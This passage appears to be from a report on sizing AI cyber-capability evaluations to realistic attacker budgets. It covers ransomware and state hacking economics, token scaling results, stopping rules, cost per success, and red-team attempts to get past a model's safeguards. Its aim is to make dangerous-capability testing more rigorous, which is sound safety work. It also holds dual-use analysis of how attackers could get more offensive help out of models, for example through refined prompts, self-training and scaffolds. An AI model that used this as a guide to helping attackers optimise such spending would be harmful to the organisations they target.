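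North Korea's known methods depend more on patience than on expensive technology. The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026) reports that the breach began in June and spread through September and October, after the hackers used a fake job interview and a tampered advertising tool to reach engineers' computers. In a separate campaign that US officials call FaceStealer, North Korean hackers took more than $400 million over 18 months by luring people into fake video meetings. They sent the invitations from earlier victims' accounts and played recordings of those victims to make the meetings look real. Each theft therefore supplied accounts and recordings for the next, which an estimate of the cost of a single attack would leave out.

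The hackers had also prepared to move the money after the theft. Elliptic, a firm that traces cryptocurrency, counted about 40,000 transactions through 12,000 wallets within days, and thought ordinary automation with human oversight was more likely to have made them than an AI agent. A test that ends when the model gets into the exchange's network leaves out this stage, which determines how much of the $6.3 billion the thieves keep.

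### Terrorist and ideological groups

A group that wants to kill people or make a political point earns nothing from an attack, so we can't estimate its budget from revenue. A ransomware gang spreads its money over many attacks, but such a group might spend everything it has on one, so its operation budget could equal its total budget.

One approach is to use the spending of a documented past programme, usually that of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The sect had trained scientists and its own production plant. An evaluator should count what it spent on weapons, not its total wealth, and should treat its chemical and biological work separately. The biological work is probably more relevant to testing AI because it failed, apparently for lack of skill rather than money, and a model might supply that skill. But very few groups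 have tried anything similar, so one sect's spending is a weak guide to the next group's budget.

The other approach is to specify a hypothetical team. Anthropic's 2026 policy uses a programme with millions of dollars and help from people with recent doctorates. A model meets the relevant threshold if it would let this team design, test, produce and spread a novel weapon with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19, and if the team would otherwise have needed to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. The baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023, so the help that later models already give doesn't raise it.

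This description is more specific about people than about money. A realistic test would pair the model with recent PhDs and exclude world-leading specialists. "Millions" could mean $2 million or $9 million, and most of it would go on salaries and a laboratory. Five scientists at $150,000 a year would cost $1.5 million over two years. If the programme had $3 million and spent 1% of it on running the model, it would have $30,000 for tokens. Another evaluator might assume 10%, which gives $300,000.

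For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic stipulates a much weaker attacker, an individual or group with a basic technical background such as an undergraduate science degree, and mentions no sum of money. Stipulating an attacker lets everyone see the assumption and argue with it, but the company being tested chooses the assumption, and there are no payment records that could reveal a bad choice.

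### Can an evaluator stand in for a state?

Some researchers doubt that any budget would make an evaluator a good substitute for a state attacker. Barnett and Thiergart argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) that a test for misuse works only if evaluators are better than attackers at finding dangerous uses of the model. They think evaluators can probably outperform amateurs but might not match a state, which has more resources and specialised expertise. Evaluators also can't find out how good they would need to be, because states keep their abilities secret.

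Evaluators can test a version of the model without safety training and fine-tune it on dangerous tasks, while an outsider has to get around the safeguards. But Barnett and Thiergart point out that evaluators lose this advantage if the attacker steals the weights, which experts think a determined state could do. The state could then work on the model for years after the evaluators had moved on to the next one.

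One reason to worry less, according to the same authors, is that a state that can already hack well might find it easier to attack directly than to spend heavily on getting a model to help. An agency with GENIE's staff gains little from a model that hacks like an average graduate. The authors make an exception for models that offer something new or save enough money to be worth the effort, including models that are worse than human experts but can automate attacks on a very large scale.

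It now looks normal for a state to have more hacking work than its staff can do. The NSA couldn't fully use 88% of the machines it had already broken into, the Pentagon can't meet the demand for cyber operations, and Cyber Command wants AI partly to run more of them. A state in this position would have good reason to pay for a model that only did routine work. The argument that states don't need the model is more convincing for a single difficult break-in, where the state can assign its best people.

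An evaluator can reproduce some of a state's advantages by giving them to the model at the start of the test. The model can begin inside the network, with a working exploit and the source code of the target's software, so it doesn't have to use tokens to get them. This costs very little compared with what a state paid for them. It doesn't reproduce secret techniques, or a scaffold that a large team has improved for years. Government evaluators with security clearances may know more about those, at least for their own country, but may not be able to publish what they know.

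How much this matters depends on which state the evaluator has in mind. A well-funded evaluation can match the spending of a bureau that pays $10,000 to $75,000 for an inbox. If the model fails at that level of spending, the result is some evidence about that bureau, but much weaker evidence about an agency that has thousands of hackers and already controls tens of thousands of machines. An evaluator who reports that the model was tested "against state actors" should specify which of the two the test represented.

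## How much extra spending buys, and where an attacker would stop

A ransomware affiliate who can afford to spend $17,000 on a victim may spend much less. If $500 of tokens gave a 30% chance of breaking in and $17,000 gave 35%, most affiliates would stop at around $500 and try another company. How much an attacker spends depends on how fast the model's success rate rises with spending and on how much a successful attack is worth.

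### How success rises with the token budget

Evaluators limit the length of each attempt to keep tests affordable. Until late 2025 these limits made little difference, because most models got stuck long before they ran out of tokens. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills, checked whether this was still true. Each ran some of its private cyber tasks on models released before and during November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, or steps by the model. Both used a form of compaction, which condenses the earlier part of a long attempt so that the model can carry on.

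AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, reports that success rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. Raising the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens let the models solve about another 8% of the tasks. That is 2.32 doublings, so each one added about 3.4 points. On a curve like this, going from 25 million to 50 million tokens adds no more than going from 1 million to 2 million.

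The long attempts were still cheap, averaging about $10 at the 50-million cap and never more than $60. Irregular's average costs ran from under $1 for easy challenges to nearly $100 for a few of the hardest. AISI warns that it ran too few attempts to measure success rates precisely, and that it can't fully separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's.

The fuller study is *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, by McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026). They got a whole capability curve from one set of attempts. They ran each attempt up to the cap, noted how many tokens the model had used when it succeeded, and counted that attempt as a failure at every smaller budget. The cyber part covers ten models released between April 2025 and April 2026. Each model made five attempts at each of 71 capture-the-flag tasks, which are puzzles in which the solver has to find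 hidden text.

All ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens by the standard of McFadyen and colleagues, who count a curve as still improving if it gains at least one point per tenfold increase in tokens. That is only 0.3 points per doubling, so a nearly flat curve would qualify.

AISI's practice network "The Last Ones" is a clearer example of how a low token cap can hide what a model can do. A human expert would need an estimated 20 hours to complete it, and no model finished it with a limit below 30 million tokens, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have reported that every model failed. McFadyen and colleagues gave five models up to 100 million tokens on the same network and counted how many of its 32 steps each completed. Three were still making progress when they reached the cap. The oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5,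 had stalled, and the newest, Anthropic's Mythos Preview, had levelled off at a high score.

Across 78 cyber tasks and 211 software tasks, AISI found that when a task takes a person twice as long, a model needs about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. Models use thousands of tokens on tasks that take a person a minute, millions on those that take an hour, and billions on those that take a week. If 50 million tokens cost $60, a billion cost $1,200, so using a model for an attack that would take an expert a week could cost several thousand dollars. However, token use varies widely around this trend, and human time is a rough measure of difficulty.

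Newer models make better use of large budgets. One recent model could handle cyber tasks of about 40 minutes with 80% reliability on 2.5 million tokens, and tasks of about four hours on 50 million. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models improved mostly by solving harder tasks and succeeding more consistently, though they also needed fewer tokens on the cyber tasks. The newest model in the study dates from April 2026, so current models can probably do more with the same money.

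### Why the gain per doubling varies

The 3.4 points per doubling is an average over one set of tasks, and the figure is very different elsewhere. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) measured spending in dollars on Cybench, a public set of 39 hacking puzzles from professional competitions. They let each model spend up to $2.10 per attempt, then rescored the recorded attempts, counting any that cost more than $0.80 as failures.

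| Tasks | Increase in cap per attempt | Gain in success | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's cyber tasks | 10 million to 50 million tokens | about 8 points | 3.4 points |
| Cybench, Claude Opus 4.8 | $0.80 to $2.10 | 18.8 points | 13.5 points |
| Cybench, DeepSeek v4 Flash | $0.80 to $2.10 | 10.3 points | 7.4 points |
| Cybench, GPT-5.5 | $0.80 to $2.10 | 2.6 points | 1.9 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million tokens | 11.7 points | 3.5 points |
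| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 to 5 million tokens | 11.9 points | 1.9 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million to 30 million tokens | 0.3 points | 0.3 points |

The last three rows come from McFadyen and colleagues. GPT-5.5 gained little on Cybench because it had already solved 91.5% of the puzzles at $0.80, which left little room to improve. An evaluator who measured only this flat part of the curve would conclude that extra money buys almost nothing, which could be quite wrong for harder targets.

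AISI suggests that extra tokens help most where the model can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit. Hacking mostly fits that description. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model's score levelled off within the usual budget.

Extra money also doesn't help an attacker when the model refuses to start. Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 of Kassianik and colleagues' attempts on Cybench, at a total cost of $1.64. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 9.4%, mostly because of refusals, and then 87.2% in a later run after OpenAI had verified the researchers' account. Other things may have changed between the two runs, but verification probably helped far more than a bigger budget would have.

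### Other ways to spend the money

An attacker can split a budget across several attempts instead of spending it all on one. On five benchmarks, McFadyen and colleagues compared a single attempt at the full token cap with ten attempts at a tenth of it, counting the ten as a success if any one worked. Splitting the budget raised success from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 67% to 70% on SWE-Bench Pro. On tasks that need long stretches of work, splitting helped only near the largest budgets, and it helped newer models less. They didn't run this comparison on cyber tasks, so an evaluator would have to try both approaches.

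Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, looked at five ways to spend a small amount of computing on a hacking agent:

- Repeated attempts, where the agent starts again from scratch until something works.
- Longer attempts, with more rounds of commands and replies.
- Prompt refinement, where the model reads the record of a failed attempt and rewrites its own instructions.
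- Self-training, where the attacker fine-tunes the model on its own successful attempts at practice tasks.
- Workflow refinement, where the model redesigns its scaffold and the attacker keeps the version that does best on practice tasks.

Repeated attempts, longer attempts and prompt refinement belong in the operation budget, and self-training and workflow refinement in the development budget.

Wei and colleagues tested these on Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, an older open-weight model, using 36 tasks from a hacking competition for high-school students. The model solved 58% of the tasks on an average first attempt. Eight hours on one H100, an AI chip, cost less than $36 and improved that result by more than 40%, which would put it above about 81%. Prompt refinement, which needs only one extra call to the model after each failure, gave the most improvement per dollar. Self-training worked with just 33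 successful examples, but too much of it made the model's attempts more alike, so repeated attempts helped less.

The tasks were easy and the model was old, so the 40% is weak evidence of what $36 would do for a current model on a company network. The more useful finding is that cheap methods differ a lot in how much they improve performance. Wei and colleagues compared their evaluation with seven earlier ones, none of which had tried prompt refinement, self-training or workflow refinement. An evaluation that only repeats attempts could therefore underestimate what an attacker with the same budget can do.

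Some of these methods work only if the attacker can start over. Someone searching a downloaded program for flaws can run it a thousand times from the same starting point, but guessing at a login page may lock the account after a few failures, and a clumsy intrusion can get the attacker's address blocked. Wei and colleagues call targets like these last two stateful, because they keep a record of what has already happened. An attacker with a 10% chance of success per attempt has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts, but loses that advantage if the target blocks them after the first.

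Attackers can partly get around this limit by studying the target and building a copy to practise on, which gives them a reason to move money from the attack itself into preparation. Attackers who don't need to rob a particular company can also switch to another with similar weaknesses.

### Expected cost per success

A low success rate can make an attack look harder than it is for someone who can retry. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes reporting the expected cost per success as well, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. It gives two examples from the company's own challenges:

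| Challenge | Success rate | Average cost per run | Average cost of a successful run | Expected cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a misused encryption scheme | 1.7% | $3.81 | $2.87 | $224 |
| Moving through a network and exploiting a publicly known flaw | 4.16% | $40.18 | $7.15 | $965 |

Dividing the $3.81 cost per run by the 0.017 success rate also gives $224. The challenge with the lower success rate costs the attacker less to solve, so ranking the two challenges by success rate alone would put their costs in the wrong order.

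The $224 is an average, so some attackers would have to spend more. If the runs are independent, an attacker who spends $224 has about a 64% chance of at least one success, and needs about $670 for a 95% chance. The estimates could also be far off. Irregular doesn't give the number of runs, but one success in 24 would produce a rate of 4.16%. If that is what happened, the true cost per success could easily be a fifth of $965, or many times higher.

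Expected cost per success also depends on when the evaluator stops a run that hasn't succeeded. In the second challenge, failed runs cost almost six times as much as successful ones because they could continue for up to 1,000 iterations. If every success came within the first $15 of spending, an attacker who stopped each run at $15 would pay at most about $360 per success.

On their difficult tasks, AISI and Irregular found that cost per success is very high at small budgets, where almost nothing succeeds. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when most of the extra money goes into runs that have already gone wrong. If the success rate rises with the logarithm of the budget, starting from zero at a budget of *b*₀, and every attempt spends its whole budget, cost per success is lowest at about 2.7 × *b*₀. For example, a model that never succeeds for less than $5 would have its lowest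 cost per success at about $14 per attempt.

The average cost per success can be much lower than the cost of the last few successes. On Cybench, the total cost of DeepSeek v4 Flash's attempts rose from $30.43 at the $0.80 cap to $48.88 at the $2.10 cap. Those totals appear to cover three attempts at every puzzle, which makes about 89 successes at the lower cap and 101 at the higher one. The average cost per success therefore rose from $0.34 to $0.48, but the 12 extra successes cost about $1.50 each, which is the figure an attacker should use when deciding whether to raise the cap. (Kassianik and colleagues report averages three times as high, apparently because they divide the cost of three attempts by the number of puzzles solved in one attempt.)

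Irregular says its measure, expected cost per success, suits attackers who have many possible targets, can retry and suffer little when they fail. It says the measure is much less useful for a spy service that wants one particular system and would alert the defenders by failing, because cheap attempts can't make up for losing the way in.

### The stopping rule

An attacker with only one chance, or only one target worth the trouble, has to decide how much to put into a single attempt. Let *V* be the value of a success in dollars and *b* the spending on the attempt. If success follows a logarithmic curve, the chance of success is

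*p*(*b*) = *a* + *k* log₂ *b*

where *k* is the gain from each doubling of spending and *a* sets the height of the curve. The attacker's expected profit is *V* × *p*(*b*) − *b*. The slope of log₂ *b* is 1/(*b* ln 2), where ln 2 is about 0.693, so one more dollar raises the chance of success by *k*/(*b* ln 2) and brings in *Vk*/(*b* ln 2) on average. The attacker should keep spending for as long as that is more than a dollar. It equals exactly one dollar when

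*b* = *Vk* / ln 2

If the ransom is $60,000 (about the median payment that Chainalysis traced for 2025), the victim has a 28% chance of paying, and the affiliate keeps 80%, a successful attack is worth $13,440 to the affiliate on average. With *k* at 0.034, from AISI's cyber tasks, the affiliate would stop spending at about $660.

Raising spending from $330 to $660 costs another $330 and increases the success rate by 3.4 percentage points, which is worth $457. Doubling it again to $1,320 costs another $660 but adds only the same $457, so the attacker would lose money on that increase.

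An attacker following this rule would spend $660, which is 11 times the cost of AISI's most expensive run. If the curve kept rising at the same rate, the extra spending would add about 12 percentage points to the success rate AISI measured. Nobody knows whether the curve keeps rising that far, and the $660 stopping point assumes that it does.

The constant *a* doesn't affect the stopping point, but it determines whether the attack is worth starting. An attacker who spends $660 loses money on average unless the chance of success is at least 4.9%. Cheaper tokens raise the chance of success at every level of spending but don't change the gain from doubling it, so the attacker still stops at $660 and succeeds more often.

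That effect could be large. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on a general index of AI ability falls about 73-fold a year, or 27-fold under a different averaging method that excludes an outlier. If the cost of hacking fell as fast, a year of progress would add 16 to 21 points to what $660 buys. The paper also finds diminishing returns among the models released in every half-year it examines. This supports using a curve that flattens out, although none of the paper's data is about hacking.

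### What the $660 leaves out

The inputs can move the result a long way:

| Change to the calculation | Value of a success | *k* | Stopping point |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $13,440 | 0.034 | $660 |
| Average ransom of $250,000–$345,000 instead of the median | $56,000–$77,280 | 0.034 | $2,700–$3,800 |
| Success only gets the attacker into the network | $2,446 | 0.034 | $120 |
| An equally good entry is for sale at $878 | $878 | 0.034 | $43 |
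| Steeper curve, as for Claude Opus 4.8 on Cybench | $13,440 | 0.135 | $2,600 |

The average ransom is arguably the right figure to use, because the attacker cares about expected income and a few large payments bring in most of the money. An affiliate who can tell in advance that a victim is small would use a lower figure.

The value assigned to a success also has to match where the test ends. If the task ends when the model gets into the network, a success is worth less than a whole ransom. Murray and colleagues' estimates for small firms imply that only 18% of break-ins get as far as deploying the ransomware. Multiplying the $13,440 by that share gives the $2,446 in the table.

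The value of *k* is the weakest input. AISI's figure is the share of a collection of tasks that models solved only at larger budgets. An attacker targeting one company wants to know how much extra spending raises the chance of success there, which can be very different. A collection of easy and impossible tasks could produce a smooth average curve even if no single task behaved like that. For a particular network, the curve may stay flat for a long time and then jump when the model finds the one flaw it needs.

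The basic rule also assumes that every attempt spends its full budget, but successful attempts stop early. Raising the cap therefore costs extra only in attempts that haven't succeeded by the time they reach it, so the best cap is $660 divided by the share of attempts still unsuccessful at the cap. If half have succeeded by then, the best cap is about $1,300.

Practice networks often have no one defending them, so real attacks probably cost more than these curves suggest. Wages, laundering and the risk of arrest reduce what a success is worth, so an attacker would spend less per attempt before stopping. But if failing costs the attacker $5,000 in servers and access they can no longer use, the difference between success and failure grows to $18,440, and the stopping point rises to about $900. The same $5,000 also makes the attack less attractive overall, so some attackers wouldn't try it.

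An attacker with limited money and plenty of victims should stop well before $660. Once the cost per success starts to rise, the next dollar is better spent on a new target. Most ransomware affiliates are probably closer to this position, so the lowest point on the cost-per-success curve is often a better guide to their spending than *Vk*/ln 2.

For a state, an evaluator can apply the rule in reverse, inferring the value of success from the spending. If *k* is 0.034, an agency willing to spend $100,000 on a single attempt is behaving as if success were worth about $2 million. The evaluator can then judge whether that figure is plausible for the target, which is easier than estimating the value of success directly.

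### Spreading development costs over many targets

The $660 applies to one attempt on one target. An attacker can justify spending far more on a scaffold or a fine-tuned model that they will reuse in later attacks.

In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) calculate the value of an attack as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding the flaw and developing the exploit.

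The stopping rule extends in the same way to a tool that serves *N* targets. Each extra point of success is worth *N* times as much, so the attacker stops spending on development at *NVk*/ln 2. Here *k* is the gain from doubling the development budget, which an evaluator would have to measure separately. If *k* were also 0.034, an affiliate planning 40 attacks would stop at about $26,000, and a group with 300 victims at about $200,000.

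A modest improvement can pay for a lot of work if the attacker uses it against many targets. A scaffold that raises the success rate by ten percentage points is worth $1,344 against one target, which might buy a day or two of a good programmer's time. Against 40 targets it is worth almost $54,000, which would employ a programmer for two and a half years at the $1,800 a month that Conti paid mango's staff. A group that sells its tool to affiliates can also count the affiliates' targets.

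An attacker gains only from the targets they can turn into money. A ransomware group that can negotiate with only five victims a month benefits little from a tool that breaks into 50. The Gentlemen affiliate whose server revealed more than 1,570 victims may have had more than it could negotiate with. A tool may also stop working once defenders recognise it, so an attacker should count only the attacks they expect to make before then.

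Language models change this calculation by making it cheaper to attack small groups of victims. Carlini and colleagues point out that an exploit for a program with 10,000 users costs less to develop than one for a program with 10 million, but nowhere near 1,000 times less. Criminals therefore concentrated on popular software and left much of the rest alone. If a model can find simple flaws for a few dollars, programs with only a few thousand users become worth attacking. An attacker may then spend very little on developing an attack for each program, but a large amount across thousands of them.

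The same researchers also measured what extra spending buys after a break-in. They had models search half a million emails from the energy company Enron for secrets such as passwords. An ordinary scanning tool cost $1.50 and found slightly more than 300 passwords. A language model cost $60 to $100 and found over 600, with fewer false alarms. They calculated that the model was worth its extra cost only if a password would sell for more than about $0.40, so an attacker who expected less would do better with the scanning tool.

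### Do attackers make these calculations?

Ransomware affiliates are unlikely to estimate *k*. The rule could still predict their behaviour if they learn by trial and error roughly when extra effort stops being profitable, or if those who waste money go out of business.

Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, argues that the need to make a profit constrains attackers. Their gains must exceed their costs on average across all attacks, including failed ones, and the costs include finding suitable victims and turning access into money. The gains are easy to overestimate. A criminal with a stolen bank password still needs a money mule to pass on the stolen funds, because banks can reverse most transfers. Mules are scarce, so stealing more passwords may bring in no more money.

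Finding the right victims can also cost more than attacking them. In one of Herley's examples, only one target in 10,000 would be profitable, but the attacker needs one attack in 20 to pay off. The attacker must therefore find a visible sign that is 500 times as common among profitable targets as among the rest, and few signs are that good. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) notes that knowing the name of someone's dog might occasionally get an attacker into their bank account, but learning the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the accounts are worth. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* adds that effort spent on individual victims is profitable only if a few people hold most of the wealth and the attacker can see who they are.

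This work explains why many possible attacks never happen, but it relies mostly on reasoning about what would be profitable, with little direct observation of criminals. It also predates capable language models, which can research a million people much more cheaply than a human can.

In *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model* (2021), Allodi, Massacci and Williams provide the best evidence on attackers' behaviour. They propose that developing a new exploit has a large fixed cost, so attackers keep using an old one until too few vulnerable machines remain. They tested this on about two million records of attacks that Symantec's security software had detected on more than a million computers. When similar machines were attacked repeatedly, a later attack was more likely to use the old flaw than a new one until about 800 days had passed. Attackers who used every flaw available to them should have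 moved on to new flaws much sooner. About 20% of attacks 1,000 days apart still used the same exploits.

Attackers did use two different flaws in the same version of Internet Explorer, which the theory predicts they would rarely do. But the published exploit code for the two was nearly identical, so the second exploit took almost no extra work to develop, which fits the theory well. If a language model makes most exploits that easy to develop, attackers may stop waiting 800 days.

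However, the data can't show that attackers were calculating. Allodi and colleagues concede that very few people may have had the skill to write exploits, or that attackers may have struggled to find suppliers. Either would produce the same delays. The regression closest to their theory explains only about a tenth of the variation in how many machines were attacked. The data are also old, since the researchers extracted them in 2013. An earlier version of the work, *The Work-Averse Attacker Model* (Allodi and Massacci, 2015), put the life of an exploit at about two years and found that its replacement depended mainly on how quickly people updated the software. That is consistent with attackers who only react when their tools stop working.

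Others doubt that attackers behave like the players in economic models. *Towards Realistic Threat Modeling* (2018) cites work questioning whether attackers have complete information or decide rationally, and points to differences in what they learn during an attack and how much they fear failing. It also notes that exploit kit sellers update their kits only when the kits' success rate falls below a commercially acceptable level. Allodi (2018), who infiltrated a Russian cybercrime market to study the question, wrote that the factors behind attackers' economic decisions remained unclear and unquantified.

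The evidence suggests that criminals avoid expensive work with a poor return, but it doesn't show that they find the most profitable level of spending. Their reluctance to change tools is a reason to expect less development spending than *NVk*/ln 2 would allow, at least until someone starts selling a finished tool. It is a weaker reason to expect short runs, because an affiliate who already uses a model doesn't have to learn or build anything to let it continue from $100 to $600, and may well let it run too long if it seems to be making progress.

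## Turning a budget into an evaluation plan

A hypothetical ransomware group has ten people, attacks 40 companies a year and can spend about $1 million a year in total. To test whether a new model would help this group, an evaluator has to set a token budget for each run, the number of runs and the amount of engineering time. Deriving these from the group's budget takes only simple arithmetic, but several steps rest on judgement.

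### From $1 million a year to $1,000 per target

An estimate built from ransoms and leaks could easily be wrong by a factor of five, so the evaluator should start with a range. The example uses a budget of $1 million, which gives a range of $200,000 to $5 million. A few expensive runs can cover much of that range, because the evaluator can rescore them at lower spending caps.

The next step is to decide what share of the budget could go to AI. There is little evidence on this, so the tenth used here ($100,000) is an assumption. The share would be higher for a group that replaced its programmers with a model, and lower for one that mostly needs to buy access and hire negotiators.

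The $100,000 would buy about 10,000 runs at $10, the average cost of AISI's long cyber attempts, or 50 person-months of work at $2,000, slightly more than Conti paid mango's staff. A sensible group would buy some of each:

| Use | Amount | What it buys |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | $40,000 | 20 person-months on the scaffold, prompts and practice networks |
| Fine-tuning | $10,000 | About 2,200 hours on an H100 chip at $4.50 an hour |
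| Practice runs | $10,000 | 1,000 runs at $10 |
| Attacks | $40,000 | $1,000 of tokens for each of 40 targets |

The first three rows make up the development budget, $60,000 in all, and the last row is the operation budget.

The evaluator can check the division by asking what the group would gain from moving money between rows. One more month of engineering costs $2,000, or $50 per target. Spending that $50 on tokens instead would raise the token budget from $1,000 to $1,050 per target. If each doubling of tokens adds 3.4 percentage points, as on AISI's cyber tasks, the increase would add about a quarter of a point. A month of engineering would probably add more than that early in the work, so a test plan that spends everything on tokens represents an attacker who spends money poorly.

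The $1,000 per target also has to be an amount an attacker would plausibly spend before giving up. An affiliate expecting the median ransom would stop at about $660, and one expecting the average ransom would stop at $2,700 or more, so $1,000 is reasonable. If the division had given $20,000 per target, the cap would have been based on the value of the ransom instead. The group could spend the $1,000 on one long run or on 100 short ones. The evaluator should try several splits on practice tasks and use the best.

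### Match labour in months and purchases in dollars

Tokens and computing cost roughly the same for everyone who pays for them, so the evaluator can match those in dollars, but the cost of labour varies. Suppose an engineer at an AI company costs $25,000 a month with overheads. The group's $40,000 would pay for 1.6 months of that engineer's time, but it pays for 20 months of work by the group's own people. An evaluator who matched the dollars would do about a twelfth of the work and underestimate what the group could do with the model.

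Matching the 20 person-months costs the evaluator $500,000, five times the group's whole AI budget. A company could therefore truthfully say it had outspent the criminals when it had only matched their effort.

Months are an imperfect unit too, because the company's engineers may work faster than criminal programmers, know the model better and already have a good scaffold. If they can show from past projects that they do in one month what a criminal programmer does in three, seven months would be enough. Time the company spent earlier on building a scaffold for its own products also counts towards the total, as long as the scaffold suits hacking. But the evaluator should state these discounts, because readers can't easily check a claim that the company's engineers are better.

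The same problem affects an older rule for setting token budgets. METR's 2024 example protocol for testing autonomous abilities sets the computing budget for a task to at least twice the cost of the human labour it would take. For the 20 hours of expert work in AISI's network "The Last Ones", the minimum budget is $4,000 at an assumed $100 an hour, but $500 at the group's $2,000 a month, or about $12.50 an hour. The rule is a sensible guide to when a model stops being cheaper than a person, but the evaluator has to decide whose pay to use in the comparison.

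### How many runs, and when to stop

With a cap of $1,000 per target, the number of targets the evaluator should test depends on how often the attack must work to be worth trying. A successful attack with a median ransom is worth about $13,440 to an affiliate, after accounting for the chance that the victim doesn't pay. Spending $1,000 on an attempt therefore makes sense only if the attack succeeds more than 7.4% of the time.

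If the model fails in all of 39 independent runs, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that its success rate is below 7.4%. So 40 runs at $1,000 each are about enough, and they cost at most $40,000. Each run has to continue until the model has deployed the ransomware, because the $13,440 is the value of a finished attack. The 40 runs should also cover many different practice networks, since repeated failures on one network aren't independent.

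One success in 40 runs would not show that the true rate is below 7.4%, since it could be as high as 11%. To bring the upper bound back below 7.4%, the evaluator would need about 62 runs in total with no second success, and slightly more to correct for having checked the results before continuing. METR's protocol uses the same procedure. The evaluator repeats the tasks until the whole confidence interval is under the threshold, with a correction for early stopping, or else treats the model as over the threshold. Treating the model as over the threshold is often cheaper, and a developer who is reluctant to do so should have to explain why.

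If the model succeeds in 20 of the first 25 runs, there's no reason to finish the other 15. Budgets matter mostly for failures.

### Where the test and the attack differ

Some test conditions make attackers look stronger than they would be. Developers often run capability tests with the safeguards off, as Anthropic did for the cyber tests in its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 (a system card is a developer's description of a model and its tests). The public gets the same model under the name Fable 5.1, with safeguards that usually pass flagged requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. A criminal with an ordinary account would therefore get much worse results than the testers did.

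The evaluator shouldn't lower the capability score to allow for this. Safeguards can fail, and they don't apply to someone who steals the weights. It is better to report what the model can do and how hard the safeguards are to defeat as separate findings, each with its own budget.

Testing should also match that second budget in working time. One contractor, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to get past Fable 5.1's safeguards, and got no complete working exploit from that model alone. That is less than half a person-month and would cost under $1,000 at the group's wages, and the group could keep someone on the problem for a year. Anthropic also used other testers and automated attackers, so the total effort was larger, but 74 hours alone would be weak evidence that the safeguards would hold against a group with 20 person-months available.

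Removing safeguards can also make a model slightly less capable. In its biology testing, Anthropic suspected that the version it had trained not to refuse had somewhat more pronounced weaknesses than the released model. An evaluator who has both versions can check for this by comparing them on harmless tasks of similar difficulty.

Practice networks also make attacks look easier than they are. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses small, undefended networks and starts the model inside them. A real group would first have to get in, at a price of perhaps $878 for purchased access that works, and then avoid being noticed by defenders. Nobody has a reliable way to adjust test results for this, so it's better to include defenders in the test, as AISI is starting to do. Where that isn't possible, the evaluator can at least record how many alerts each run would have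 set off, because a model that scans every machine at once may do well in a test but get thrown out of a real network in minutes.

However, criminals have months to work on a model, whereas METR had access to Mythos 5.1 for ten business days, half the EU Code's example period. METR's protocol calls for adjusting the score to account for further months of elicitation, but there is no settled way to do this. The adjustment could be large. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which better elicitation improved a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have.

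The model may also change during those months. AISI tested one version of Mythos Preview before release and a newer one afterwards. The newer version completed "Cooling Tower", a practice network no model had solved before, in three of ten attempts. An evaluator who tests an early version should repeat at least the hardest tasks on the final one.

Attackers may also get more out of a model than a test does because they may have better scaffolds. AISI deliberately uses a simple scaffold for its narrow cyber tasks and accepts that this understates what models can do. Irregular suggests adding a buffer to the cost figures to account for attackers with better agents or elicitation. But it also notes that an unskilled attacker who can't reproduce the evaluator's setup will pay more per success.

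Finally, the evaluator tests once, while many groups try at the same time. Chainalysis cited counts of up to 85 active extortion groups in 2025. If each had an independent 3% chance of building a scaffold that worked, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 92%. The true figure is lower because the groups would make many of the same mistakes, but one success can spread to the rest by sale, theft or a leak. The correction for multiple groups applies to the development budget, because other groups' work can give a group a better tool but not more tokens to use against a particular company.

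### Falling token prices

The group's $1,000 will buy more next year, but how much more depends on what the evaluator holds fixed. List prices for the strongest models have fallen fairly slowly in recent months. In June 2026 Anthropic priced Fable 5 and Mythos 5 at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, under half of what it charged for Mythos Preview. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the 5.1 models cost the same. The 5.2 models, released in November, cost $8 and $40.

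The wider market shows a similar split. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found that token prices halve every 1.1 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones, but found no clear decline for flagship models.

Prices per token don't reflect most of the fall in what a task costs, because a cheaper model can now do what only an expensive one could do a year ago, often with fewer tokens. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated in *The Price of Progress* that the cost of reaching a given score on tests of science, mathematics and programming fell by a factor of five to ten a year between April 2024 and November 2025. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) reports about the same rate. If costs fell tenfold a year, a task that costs $50,000 today would cost $5,000 in a year and $500 in two.

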